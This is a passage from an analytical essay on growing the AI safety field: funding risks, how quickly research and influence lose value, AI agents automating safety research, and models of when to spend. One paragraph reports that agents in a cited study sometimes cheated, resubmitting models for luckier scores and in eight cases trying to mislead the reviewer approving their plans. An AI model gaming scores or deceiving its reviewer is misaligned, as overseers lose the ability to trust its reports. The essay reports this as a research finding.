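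Money is one possible cause of drift. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was asking job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Its leaders were reportedly worried that staff cared more about money than about the mission. In November, after the company's shares began trading, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that critics expected the listing to test its commitment to safety. Both reports describe fears of drift and don't provide evidence that it has happened.

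The same money could influence the organisations that are supposed to check AI companies. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that donors from Anthropic share friends, advisers, sources of information and a financial interest in the company's success, so they will tend to fund similar things even without coordinating. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* adds that recipients could lose public credibility. METR, which evaluates advanced models, told the magazine that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives for this reason. This protects METR's independence but cuts it off from one of the field's fastest-growing sources of funds.

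Cotton-Barratt notes that a movement can attract more people by dropping its least popular ideas, but may lose something essential. A field that replaced concern about losing control of AI with general support for responsible AI might be able to grow much larger, but it might also do much less about the risk it was founded to address.

Scandals can quickly lower the limit on growth. Effective altruism's reputation suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and one of the movement's main donors, received a 25-year sentence for fraud. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the movement's ideas were recovering in the technology circles that AI has made rich. But people who work in AI and already know the movement are easier to win back than government officials or voters, who may remember little about it except the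 fraud.

### How much of the money was FTX's

FTX also shows how badly a past growth rate can mislead. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, estimated that the money available to effective altruism had grown from \$10 billion in 2015 to \$32.3 billion in mid-2022, or 21% a year. That total included \$17 billion held by Bankman-Fried. They published the estimate on 24 October 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks later.

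Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, the 2022 total is \$15.3 billion and the growth rate is about 6% a year, or closer to 7% if we count from the end of 2015. Over nine years, a sum grows 5.6-fold at 21% a year and 1.7-fold at 6%. A funder planning for 2035 with the higher rate would have expected more than three times as much money as one using the lower rate.

Estimates suggest that the community's money outside FTX also roughly halved in a year, entirely because one donor's fortune shrank. The 2021 estimate in the Forethought footnote was \$29.5 billion without FTX. Cook and Corlouer kept the 2021 figure of \$7.1 billion for smaller donors, but put the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and main backer of Coefficient Giving, at only \$8.2 billion.

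A sudden gain can do harm before it disappears. *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, a forum thread about preparing for the next wave of donations, describes a general feeling that the community was not ready for the FTX money in 2022 and that this harmed its culture. After FTX went bankrupt, organisations that had expanded because of promised grants had to find other funders or shrink. Those that had already spent grant money also worried that they would have to return it, because the bankruptcy led to demands for repayment.

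### Dependence on AI company shares

Much of the money that people now expect is in Anthropic shares. The company sold shares to the public at \$83 each on 18 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that they began trading the next day at \$111.50 and closed at \$87.64 on 23 November. By 24 November they were below the \$83 sale price, according to *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly \$500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026). On 4 December they rose 11% to \$91.88, according to *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026).

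Canelakes cites an estimate that charitable commitments by the company and its employees were worth about \$156 billion at \$95 a share. At the 23 November price, they were worth \$144 billion. The \$12 billion difference is more than six times what Manifund expects its listed safety funders to give in 2026. Most of the \$156 billion may go to other causes, so the amount that reaches AI safety is even less certain than the total.

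The seven founders have separately promised 80% of their shares, worth \$112 billion at the original price. In its filing, the company calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders may have to wait up to a year before selling, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, donors can put shares into funds that have no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

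Anthropic's charitable fund could grow faster than the company's value. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company is committing 5% of its shares to the fund and may add another 2% for each 50% increase in its value. If the company's value rose by half and the board added the shares, the fund would own 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, making the fund worth 2.1 times as much. If the company's value fell by half, the fund's value would also fall by half.

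Anthropic's situation differs from that of FTX. Transformer points out that Anthropic sells a product that earns revenue. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, told the magazine that even if the whole industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations that employees had made from legitimately earned shares. A crash would therefore end future grants without undoing past ones. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025, so they can't take it back for personal use, although its value still depends on the company.

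This dependence weakens the argument from compounding more than an ordinary investment risk would. Shares in AI companies do best if AI keeps improving quickly, and quick improvement also makes early arrival more likely. If advanced AI hasn't arrived by 2045, a long slump in the industry is one of the likelier reasons, and a slump would have destroyed much of the donors' wealth. Someone planning for 2045 should therefore use the growth expected in worlds where advanced AI arrives late, which may be much lower than the average over all worlds. The link isn't perfect, because regulation or a lasting technical obstacle could delay full automation while AI companies remained very profitable.

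### Replies to the doubts about growth

Defenders of the argument can lower the growth rate to allow for these risks. Cook and Corlouer did something similar when they assumed that the growth of money would fall from 20% to 8.5% a year within ten years. If the rate fell steadily from the end of 2026, a sum would grow 3.5-fold by 2035 and about 8-fold by 2045, compared with 5-fold and 32-fold at a constant 20%. A small yearly risk of collapse can also be treated as a lower growth rate. With growth of 20% and a 3% chance each year of losing everything, the expected growth rate is about 16%, though there is a 44% chance that nothing will be left in 2045.

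A single average rate can still give the wrong answer, because the value of a unit depends on the size of the field. Suppose that in 2045 the field is equally likely to be 32 times its present size or the same size as today, which averages 16.5 times. At θ = 1, using that average would put the value of a researcher who recruits nobody but stays in the field at 0.06 of today's value. But the researcher is worth 0.03 in the large field and 1 in the small one, which averages 0.52. The chance that growth will stall makes people who would stay anyway far more valuable than the average rate implies.

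Departures spread evenly across the field also matter less for recruiters than they seem to. If half the field leaves, half of a recruiter's recruits probably leave too, but at θ = 1 each person who remains is worth twice as much. Recruiting loses value when a recruiter's own recruits leave more often than others do, or when community organisations shrink while governments and companies keep hiring.

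Governments and the public may raise the ceiling. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* mentions the British and American AI institutes, the bodies that enforce the European Union's AI Act, and new grants from foundations outside effective altruism, including Hewlett and MacArthur. If outside interest raised the ceiling from 22,000 to 110,000, the relative value of a recruit in 2045 would rise from 0.39 to 0.76. That is still below 1, and it would be lower if governments would have hired many of these people anyway. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that when outside events drive a movement's growth, making it larger today may have much less effect in the long run. Helping to shape what the movement becomes could still matter a great deal.

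A warning event, such as a serious accident caused by AI systems, might restart growth after it had stalled. Renewed growth would help the field, but it supports the argument from compounding only if early work lets the field benefit more from the event. An extra recruit in 2026 would hardly change how many people an accident in 2036 alarmed, but an extra organisation with experienced managers could change how many of them found useful work. The reply therefore supports building the capacity to absorb a surge much more than it supports recruiting as many people as possible beforehand.

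### Signs that growth is ending

Because the growth rate falls so slowly at first, headcounts alone would give little warning. Several other changes would be worth watching for:

- The field adds the same number of people each year instead of a rising number. On the logistic curve, yearly additions peak when the field is half full, so the ceiling is about twice the size at that point. The straight line that fits McAleese's non-technical count would be a sign of this if it continued.
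- Applications fall although programmes still have money and mentors, which suggests that the supply of willing people is running out.
- Applications keep rising but graduates wait longer for jobs. In that case the limit is employers or supervisors, and funders can do something about it.
- It costs more to bring in each person who would not otherwise have joined.
- Departures catch up with arrivals, particularly among people with enough experience to train others.
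- People who hear about AI safety for the first time become more likely to oppose it.
- A growing share of new work has little to do with preventing a catastrophe.
- Budgets depend more heavily on one donor or on the share price of one company.

One bad year is weak evidence that a programme can't grow further. A programme that slows down may need another manager, and its funder should check for that first.

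## Checking what accumulated work will still be worth

A field can grow for twenty years and still be badly prepared if what it has built up doesn't suit the AI that arrives. Its researchers may have studied a kind of system that developers have since abandoned. Its advisers may know people who no longer have influence. AI systems may do the work it trained people to do. Headcounts and publication counts don't reflect these losses, because a 2026 paper on a forgotten method still counts as a paper in 2045. To compare arrival dates, we first have to subtract depreciation, the yearly loss of value as circumstances change, from the growth rate.

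### How quickly research goes out of date

Cook and Corlouer needed depreciation rates for their 2022 model of when funders should spend their money. They divided what the money buys into research and influence. Research is the ability to make advanced AI go well if one fully controls the system, and it includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is control over how AI is developed, whether through personal contacts or laws.

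Cook guessed that research loses 3% of its value a year, with a 90% range of 1% to 20%. At 3%, about three quarters of the value is left after nine years and a little over half after 19. At 20%, only about 2% is left after 19 years. Cook spent "at least five minutes" choosing each of the model's inputs, and only five minutes on some.

Cook based the guess on an estimate that, if advanced AI doesn't arrive until 2050, between 1% and 30% of the research on the language models of 2022 will still be useful. Cook spread the loss over 38 years, which gives yearly rates of about 3% to 11%. But 2050 was only 28 years away, and spreading the loss over 28 years gives about 4% to 15%. At the chosen rate of 3%, 43% of the research would still be useful in 2050, which is above the top of Cook's range. One defence of the 3% rate is that the stock also contains people and work on other subjects, which may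 last longer than findings about one generation of models.

The history of training from human preferences gives a rough test of whether older safety work keeps its value. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI used the technique on GPT-2, an early language model. People picked the best of several continuations of a text, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the researchers trained GPT-2 to write text that the second model would rate highly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct faults in small language models. When the fault was power seeking, 95% of the agents' methods trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, mostly with a 2023 technique called direct preference optimisation.

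The central idea of learning from comparisons therefore survived, and so did the rule that training should not move a model too far from its starting point, but most of the rest did not. Direct preference optimisation needs no second model to predict choices. The agents rarely needed human judges, because they built nearly all their training examples from the model's own answers and simple rules. The comparisons that people made for GPT-2 are of little use for training a 2026 model. If the 2019 work lost 3% of its value a year, it would keep 81% after seven years. That seems reasonable for the idea but far too high for the data and the trained models.

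This subject is also one that succeeded. Other safety research in 2019 used agents that learned by trial and error in games or simple simulated worlds, and much of it studied how such an agent could learn what people would object to. That question became less pressing once developers started with models already trained on vast amounts of human writing. Taylor and MacAskill make the same contrast in their note for Forethought. They suggest that today's approach may be unusually safe because it is easier to give human values to a system trained on text than to one trained from scratch to win at StarCraft. They think AI that arrives soon is especially likely to come from today's approach. By 2045 developers may have moved to another one, and research on language models could then lose its value as quickly as research on game-playing agents did.

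Descriptions of problems seem to stay useful longest. Reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flawed measure of success, was a familiar safety problem in 2019 and is one of the ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied. Benchmarks, standard sets of test problems, become outdated sooner. Chen and colleagues warn that researchers have to adapt them to each model, because more capable models find the tasks easier.

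One of its experiments measured how much earlier research helps later research. Before the agents started work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, other agents normally surveyed the published methods. With the survey, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap between the model's original scores and perfect ones. Without it, they closed 20.7%, so by this measure the survey accounted for about 30% of the progress. But each figure comes from a single run, and the complete system closed only 23.3% of the gap in a separate comparison, so chance could explain much of the difference. The experiment may also understate how much earlier work helped, because the agents without a survey had still learned from published papers during training. The papers the agents relied on most dated from 2023 and 2024. Any help from 2019 work reached them mainly through later research that built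 on it.

### Subtracting the loss from the growth rate

If a contribution grows at a rate m and loses a share d of its value each year, its net annual growth rate is (1 + m)(1 − d) − 1. This is close to m − d when both rates are small.

Suppose someone starts a new research direction at the end of 2026. Students and other researchers extend it, so its results grow by 25% a year before depreciation. The whole field grows by 20% a year, and θ is 1. The table gives the value of the original contribution on each arrival date, relative to its value if AI arrived at the end of 2026.

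| Yearly loss | Where the rate comes from | m after the loss | AI arrives in 2035 | AI arrives in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No depreciation | 25% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 3% | Cook's chosen rate | 21% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4.2% | 30% still useful after 28 years | 20% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 15% | 1% still useful after 28 years | 6% | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The break-even loss is 4% a year. At Cook's chosen rate, the research direction is worth slightly more if AI arrives late, but at the rates that follow from Cook's answer about language models, it is worth less, possibly much less. The case for this contribution would depend on a number someone guessed in a few minutes, because few growth estimates are accurate enough to settle a difference of one percentage point.

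The subtraction assumes that the rest of the field keeps up to date. That is reasonable when newcomers learn the current methods and only older work has aged. But if a new kind of AI suddenly made nearly all safety research obsolete, everyone's contribution would shrink together, and at θ = 1 that shared loss would cancel out, just as shared growth does. Depreciation then reduces the value of present work only if that work loses more of its value than the rest of the field's does. This is a greater risk for a specialist in one company's current models than for someone whose methods apply to many kinds of system.

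### Why influence fades faster

Cook guessed that influence loses value at 25% a year, a half-life of 2.8 years. About a tenth would be left after nine years and less than 1% after 19. The 90% range for the half-life runs from about 12 weeks to 4.6 years, and at the slowest of these rates about 6% would be left by 2045. Cook and Corlouer give two reasons for the decline. The developers that safety workers can influence may become less important, and the number of developers and people working on AI may grow, which would reduce anyone's share of the influence.

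Taylor and MacAskill's scenarios for Forethought include more specific ways to lose access. Other companies could overtake the present leaders, a government could run the leading project, or China could take the lead. They give an additional reason to expect China to lead if advanced AI arrives late. The later AI research is automated, the more the surge in capabilities that follows may depend on making chips in large numbers, and China may be better than the United States at expanding industrial production quickly. They therefore think that building a safety community in China is worth more on longer timelines, especially since it would take many years.

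These reasons support a large loss, though not necessarily one of 99%. If China and the United States are equally likely to lead in 2045, the chance of Chinese leadership halves the expected value of contacts in American companies. If there is also an even chance that new companies or a government project will have replaced the present American leaders, a quarter of the value remains. Staff turnover would reduce it further. But a constant half-life implies that an adviser whom officials have trusted for ten years is no more secure than one they met last month, which is probably too pessimistic about the few relationships that last.

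Influence may also become harder to acquire. Cook expected competition to raise its price to about 30 times its 2022 level. If that happened within nine years, buying the remaining tenth of a unit then would cost three times what the whole unit cost originally. Early contacts can therefore be worth having even though most fade, as long as someone maintains the ones that survive.

### Ord's picture of 2035

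In the 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord imagines how much could change by 2035, when the United States would be in the presidential term after next. A financial crash might have ruined today's leading AI companies. American limits on chip exports might have backfired by giving China 13 years to build its own chip industry. China might have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Unemployment from AI might be above 10%, and the public might feel strongly about the technology and support laws that nobody would consider today.

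Ord gives no probabilities for these events. The evidence for them is how much changed in the nine years before the essay, which included a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. When that period began, there were no large language models, and researchers had not yet published the transformer, the design those models depend on. A safety plan from early 2017 that relied on the details of the leading AI systems would have needed rewriting by 2026.

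A long wait could also damage the reputation of the people who gave the warnings, because the public may conclude that they were wrong about the danger as well as the date. They could then lose influence even if all their organisations and contacts survive. Ord expects some of this damage in 2027, because many news outlets reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a precise forecast although it was meant as an illustration. People can reduce this risk by giving a range of dates, since a 2027 without those changes doesn't contradict a forecast that runs from 3 to 100 years.

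Ord also concludes that people who take late arrival seriously should be less keen on plans that depend on the details of today's world, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever now runs companies and governments. He thinks they should be more open to ideas that could not work yet. For example, a draft law with no chance in 2026 might pass quickly if millions of people had lost their jobs, and it would help to have worked out the details beforehand. Old work can therefore also gain value as the world changes, a possibility that a steady rate of depreciation leaves out.

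### Institutions that outlast their founders

Influence lasts longer when it doesn't depend on particular people. An adviser's access to a minister ends when the minister loses office, but a public body keeps its staff, budget and legal or customary powers unless a new government removes them. A law applies to whichever company takes the lead, if that company operates where the law is in force.

The UK's AI Security Institute is young, but it has already survived a change of government. It began in 2023 under Rishi Sunak, who lost power in July 2024. The new government kept the institute and in 2025 changed its name from the AI Safety Institute. In December 2026, the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* described an evaluation of three OpenAI models on a realistic company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. The institute ran the tests with the models'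 cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do. It therefore still had special access to a leading developer's models more than two years after Sunak left office.

Three years is barely longer than Cook's half-life of 2.8 years, so this case can't show what will survive until 2035. The institute is also a success chosen in hindsight. Although it has survived, its change of name from safety to security reflects a shift in emphasis that its first supporters might not have wanted. It would also lose much of its value if the leading developers were in a country that refused to cooperate with it. Still, its budget and access have grown since 2023, whereas influence with Cook's half-life would have roughly halved over the same period.

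### What AI researchers can already do

A trained researcher should keep their value better than a paper does, because people can learn new methods. The greater threat to that value is that AI systems may do the same work more cheaply. If they can, thousands of extra researchers in 2035 might add little to the work of millions of AI systems.

In the most direct test, Chen and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed its own, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, and then tried again. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

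The agents made progress on all ten faults. An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that the best methods closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking. For every fault, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

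For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about \$4 an hour in model fees, while each researcher received \$150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about \$130, excluding training hardware, compared with up to \$1,200 for one researcher's idea.

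The comparison gave the agents an advantage. They saw their scores and could try about 150 methods, while the researchers had one attempt and no feedback. The scoring was also harsh on single attempts, because a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

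They also found that an experienced researcher's advice on where to start gave the AI agents no measurable benefit, which is less encouraging for people who hope to direct AI workers. The 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents in both groups could read the published research, so the experiment doesn't show that human work is useless.

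AI agents have also worked on a more basic research problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked them to find ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that after 800 hours of combined work, the agents had closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, and that the work cost about \$18,000, or \$22 an hour, including training. Here too, the agents could measure their success with a score.

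### Where people still have an advantage

Many safety questions have no such score. Nobody can check whether a proposed study will reduce the danger from systems that don't yet exist, so researchers have to judge which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make the same judgments as people.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them. Four researchers rated each group of three proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The models agreed with it about 41% to 60% of the time,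 where guessing would give 50%. The best was Claude Fable 5, which scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the most.

Baig and colleagues found some specific causes of failure. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' estimated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Without that question, accuracy on 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, so the gap could close fairly soon.

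The 77% figure also overstates the human advantage. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The 77% applies to cases that one person found clear, and it measures agreement with other researchers. A proposal they all liked might still have produced no useful results. The test therefore shows that trained people share some judgment that AI models lacked in August 2026, but not how much that judgment improves research.

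Broader tests gave similar results. In November 2026, Hong gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). AI agents also need supervision, since 39 of the 1,601 methods in the study by Chen and colleagues involved cheating. Usually the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan.

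### Whether AI workers replace people or multiply them

The value of a larger workforce depends on whether AI does the same work as the extra people or makes them more productive. Manifund expects safety funders to give \$1.85 billion in 2026. If they spent a tenth of that on AI agents at \$22 an hour, they would get about 4,200 full-time years of work (at 2,000 hours a year), almost four times what the 1,100 people in McAleese's count provide in a year. If an agent's hour were as useful as a person's, a new recruit would be one of 5,300 workers instead of one of 1,100. At θ = 1, the recruit's work would be worth only about a fifth as much as without the agents.

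Now suppose a project takes 10 hours of judgment and 90 hours of experiments, and agents can do only the experiments. A researcher can then direct ten projects in the time one used to take. The recruit and everyone else each produce ten times as much, so the recruit's share of the field's work stays the same. At θ = 1, the value of having recruited them doesn't change either, and it falls only when agents can also supply the judgment.

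The arrival date affects how soon that happens. The long timeline puts full automation of AI research at the end of 2045, so AI systems cannot do all of that work before then. Rapid progress by AI researchers in 2026 is therefore partly evidence that advanced AI will come early. If it comes late, something must have slowed that progress, and human researchers will probably be needed for longer than present trends suggest. Someone who assumes both a 2045 arrival and the replacement of nearly all safety researchers by 2030 needs to explain why AI could do safety research so long before it could do the rest of AI research.

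Money has an advantage over trained people because a donor can decide later whether to hire humans or use AI systems, which don't need years of recruiting and training. But the donor would still need worthwhile work for the AI systems to do.

### Research agendas for AI workers

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a forum post, argues that even a hopelessly incomplete line of research could be valuable because people can hand it to AI systems to continue. The better people understand the research, the better they can direct those systems and decide whether it is worth pursuing. Without that understanding, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment. The post applies this argument especially to theories of how intelligent agents reason and make decisions, which human researchers might not turn into practical methods for decades.

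The argument makes foundational research more attractive, but it doesn't particularly favour late arrival. It works even if capable AI researchers appear within months, and it was meant for people who expect that. More time would let people develop an agenda further before handing it over to AI, but they could also spend that time pursuing a mistaken one.

One commenter on the post thought that short timelines still reduce the value of such research by about a factor of ten, because the same hours could go to safety work on existing systems or to policy. The commenter also worried that flawed theories could mislead the AI researchers who inherit them. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues did follow published research closely. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which built on a 2023 paper. They could drop an approach when another scored better, as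 they did for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), but in decision theory they would have no such score to show them that they should change approach.

Other commenters disagreed about who would direct the AI workers. One argued that company leaders will decide what their agents study, so researchers should make their ideas credible to those leaders now. Another replied that outsiders could pursue any agenda they like as long as one leading company sells access to its models. Sceptics answered that companies may keep most of their computing power for their own research, or sell their best models only to large and trusted customers. In that case, supporters of a good agenda would also need access to whichever developers were then in the lead, and Cook estimates that only about a tenth of the supporters' current influence would remain after nine years.

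## Deciding when to build capacity and when to spend it

An organisation that spends twenty years recruiting and training people reduces no risk if AI arrives before any of them do direct work. Each year, people and money can go towards building more capacity, which compounds, or towards reducing risk directly, and nobody knows how many years remain before AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt pointed out in 2015 that movement building can't always be better than direct work, but that it is hard to say when to switch from one to the other.

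### Patient philanthropy and the effect of a deadline

Economists first studied this problem in the case of money. Patient philanthropy is the view that a donor may do more good by investing now and giving much later. At 5% a year after inflation, a sum grows about 130-fold in a century. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, analysed how a donor should divide money between present projects and investment when other funders are less patient. In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, Trammell argued that the extra money and better knowledge donors gain by waiting outweigh risks such as financial losses or a change in society's values.

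In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines giving \$10 billion today to poor people, who put it in an index fund and earn 7% a year. Bouchard's objection is that if waiting is so profitable, the recipients can invest the money themselves. This objection has less force for AI safety, because individuals can't invest a cash gift and later buy a safer world with it. But the case for waiting is weaker too, since *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

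The arrival of advanced AI also sets a deadline for spending, because money still in the bank when people lose control of AI can't prevent that loss. At 5% a year, a donor's money grows only 1.6-fold by the end of 2035 and 2.5-fold by the end of 2045, so most of the advantage of a century's wait disappears.

If the arrival date of advanced AI were known, the schedule would be easy to calculate. Suppose a group grows by 25% in any year when everyone trains newcomers, and doesn't grow when everyone does direct work. With n years left, starting direct work now yields n years of work per present member. Training for a year first yields 1.25 × (n − 1). This is larger when n is more than five, so the group should train newcomers until five years are left and then switch to direct work.

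Suppose the arrival date is unknown, and AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year. Starting direct work now yields an expected 10 years of work per member, while training for a year first yields 1.25 × 0.9 × 10, or 11.25, so the group should train. But if AI hasn't arrived a year later, the same calculation gives the same answer, and the group never does any direct work. The group will switch to direct work only if, over time, the yearly chance of arrival rises, growth slows, or extra capacity becomes less useful.

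### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer built the most detailed model of this problem for AI safety in 2022. In their model, one funder controls all the money set aside for reducing risks from AI, decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence, and invests the rest. Research includes skilled researchers as well as knowledge, so some of this spending is what other people would call building capacity.

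With M for money, R for research and I for influence, and with Cook's main guesses filled in, the three stocks change each year as follows:

- change in M = rM − a − b
- change in R = a^0.3 − 0.03R
- change in I = b^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25I

Here a and b are the amounts spent on research and influence, and r is the growth rate of invested money, which falls from 20% towards 8.5%. The last terms in the second and third lines are the yearly losses from depreciation. The factor c shrinks as more people compete to influence AI developers.

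The exponents represent diminishing returns within each year. Doubling research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling spending on influence directly produces only 1.15 times as much new influence. The I^0.3 term is there because influence also makes it easier to gain more influence. Cook gave research no such term because the two main effects of existing research might cancel out. It opens up problems that people can work on in parallel, but it also gives newcomers more to learn.

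The model then combines research and influence into a single measure of preparedness, S:

S = (wR^ρ + (1 − w)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight w sets how much research matters relative to influence, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1, they are perfect substitutes. Cook chose 0.3, reasoning that safety is mainly a technical problem but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing developers.

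Preparedness determines the chance that AI goes well:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. Q, the chance of success, is near zero when preparedness is low, reaches 50% at S₀, and levels off near 100%. The constant k sets how steep the curve is. An extra unit of preparedness raises Q most when Q is around 50%, about six and a half times as much as when Q is 4%.

Finally, the model weights each year's chance of success by the probability p(t) that AI arrives in that year:

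U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−δt) dt

The discount rate δ, which Cook set at 2% a year, covers other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The best schedule maximizes U. Cook and Corlouer found it numerically, because the equations have no neat solution.

### The result in favour of faster spending

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and up to 35% in some cases. They put actual spending at 3% or less. For example, they assumed that Open Philanthropy would devote a sixth of its capital to AI risk, and the \$80 million it spent on the problem in 2021 was under 3% of that sixth. The table shows the average yearly rates they found for 2022 to 2030. The difficulty levels differ mainly in the chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022.

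| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25% chance of success) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

These are approximate, and the post gives slightly different figures in places, such as 6.5% for the last cell.

In the table, a harder problem calls for faster spending if AI is likely by 2030, because the funder has to move up the curve quickly. It calls for slower spending if AI is likely around 2050, because the funder can let the money grow until there is enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

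Diminishing returns within each year are a reason to spread spending over many years, rather than spend everything at once or save it all for the end. With an exponent of 0.3, spending \$100 million a year for ten years buys five times as much research as spending \$1 billion in one year, before depreciation. Money that has grown tenfold buys only twice as much research in a given year. When Cook and Corlouer assumed weaker diminishing returns, the best schedule involved faster spending.

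A better schedule sometimes improves the odds only slightly. Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the best schedule raised U by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. In November 2022, Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random. In that simulation, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The 35% rate is therefore advice for people who are sure that AI is close and safety is hard, while the best rate for those unsure of the inputs is much closer to what funders were already spending.

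### Betting on late arrival while expecting AI soon

Some people think AI will probably come soon but that nothing can be done in time, so they work for the less likely worlds in which it comes late. In the model, this is only occasionally right. It is right only if the chance of success now is low, the funder can reach a steep part of the curve within a few decades, and the discount rate is low. Influence must also either stay close to its current price or not matter much, because a funder who waits will have to buy it later.

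In Cook and Corlouer's example, the median arrival date is 2030 and the chance of success is only 0.1% if AI arrives immediately. At that level, an extra unit of preparedness raises the chance of success about 250 times less than it would at 50%. Almost any spending on early arrival is wasted, so saving for a late arrival makes sense even though it is less likely. If the problem is so hard that the chance of success will stay very low this century whatever the funder does, this reason for saving disappears, and steady spending is better.

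The reverse bet can also be right. A funder who expects AI around 2050 should sometimes spend heavily now, if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades fast or will soon become expensive. Cook and Corlouer thought this bet deserved more study because the opportunity to make it will not last.

### The second model, in which capacity grows

Cook and Corlouer's alternate model is closer to the argument from compounding. The funder has a stock of capacity, C, made up of things that grow, such as skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge. Each year the funder converts an amount x of it into direct work, W. This might mean applying safety ideas to current systems or asking favours of developers and policymakers. Leaving aside last-minute spending, the equations are:

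- change in C = rC − x
- change in W = x^0.3 × c − 0.5W

Capacity grows at 40% a year at first, and the rate falls towards 20%. Direct work fades at a rate of 0.5, which leaves 61% after one year and 37% after two, although Cook's text gives 37% for one year. The chance of success again follows an S-shaped curve, but it now depends only on direct work, so unused capacity contributes nothing.

If the median arrival date for advanced AI is 2040 or 2050, the best plan spends up to about 3% of capacity a year in the early years. For a 2030 median, it spends 5–10% a year. Most of the effort should therefore go into building capacity, whereas spending it was the better choice in the first model.

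In the first model, research bought today keeps most of its value for a decade, and money grows at 20% a year or less. In the second, direct work done ten years before AI arrives loses over 99% of its value by the time it does, while capacity growing at even 20% a year becomes six times as large. The models' advice conflicts less than it seems to, because a grant to train researchers counts as spending in the first model and as building in the second. A funder could follow both by spending money quickly on people who keep building capacity.

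In every case of the second model, the heaviest conversion begins after the single most likely arrival date. This is hard to accept, because in practice it would mean being unready in the year AI is most likely to arrive. Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting is better as long as capacity grows faster than the probability of arrival declines. They used a probability curve that starts at zero, which gives AI almost no chance of arriving in the first few years, and they acknowledge that a more realistic chance of early arrival would raise the early conversion rate.

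### What the models leave out

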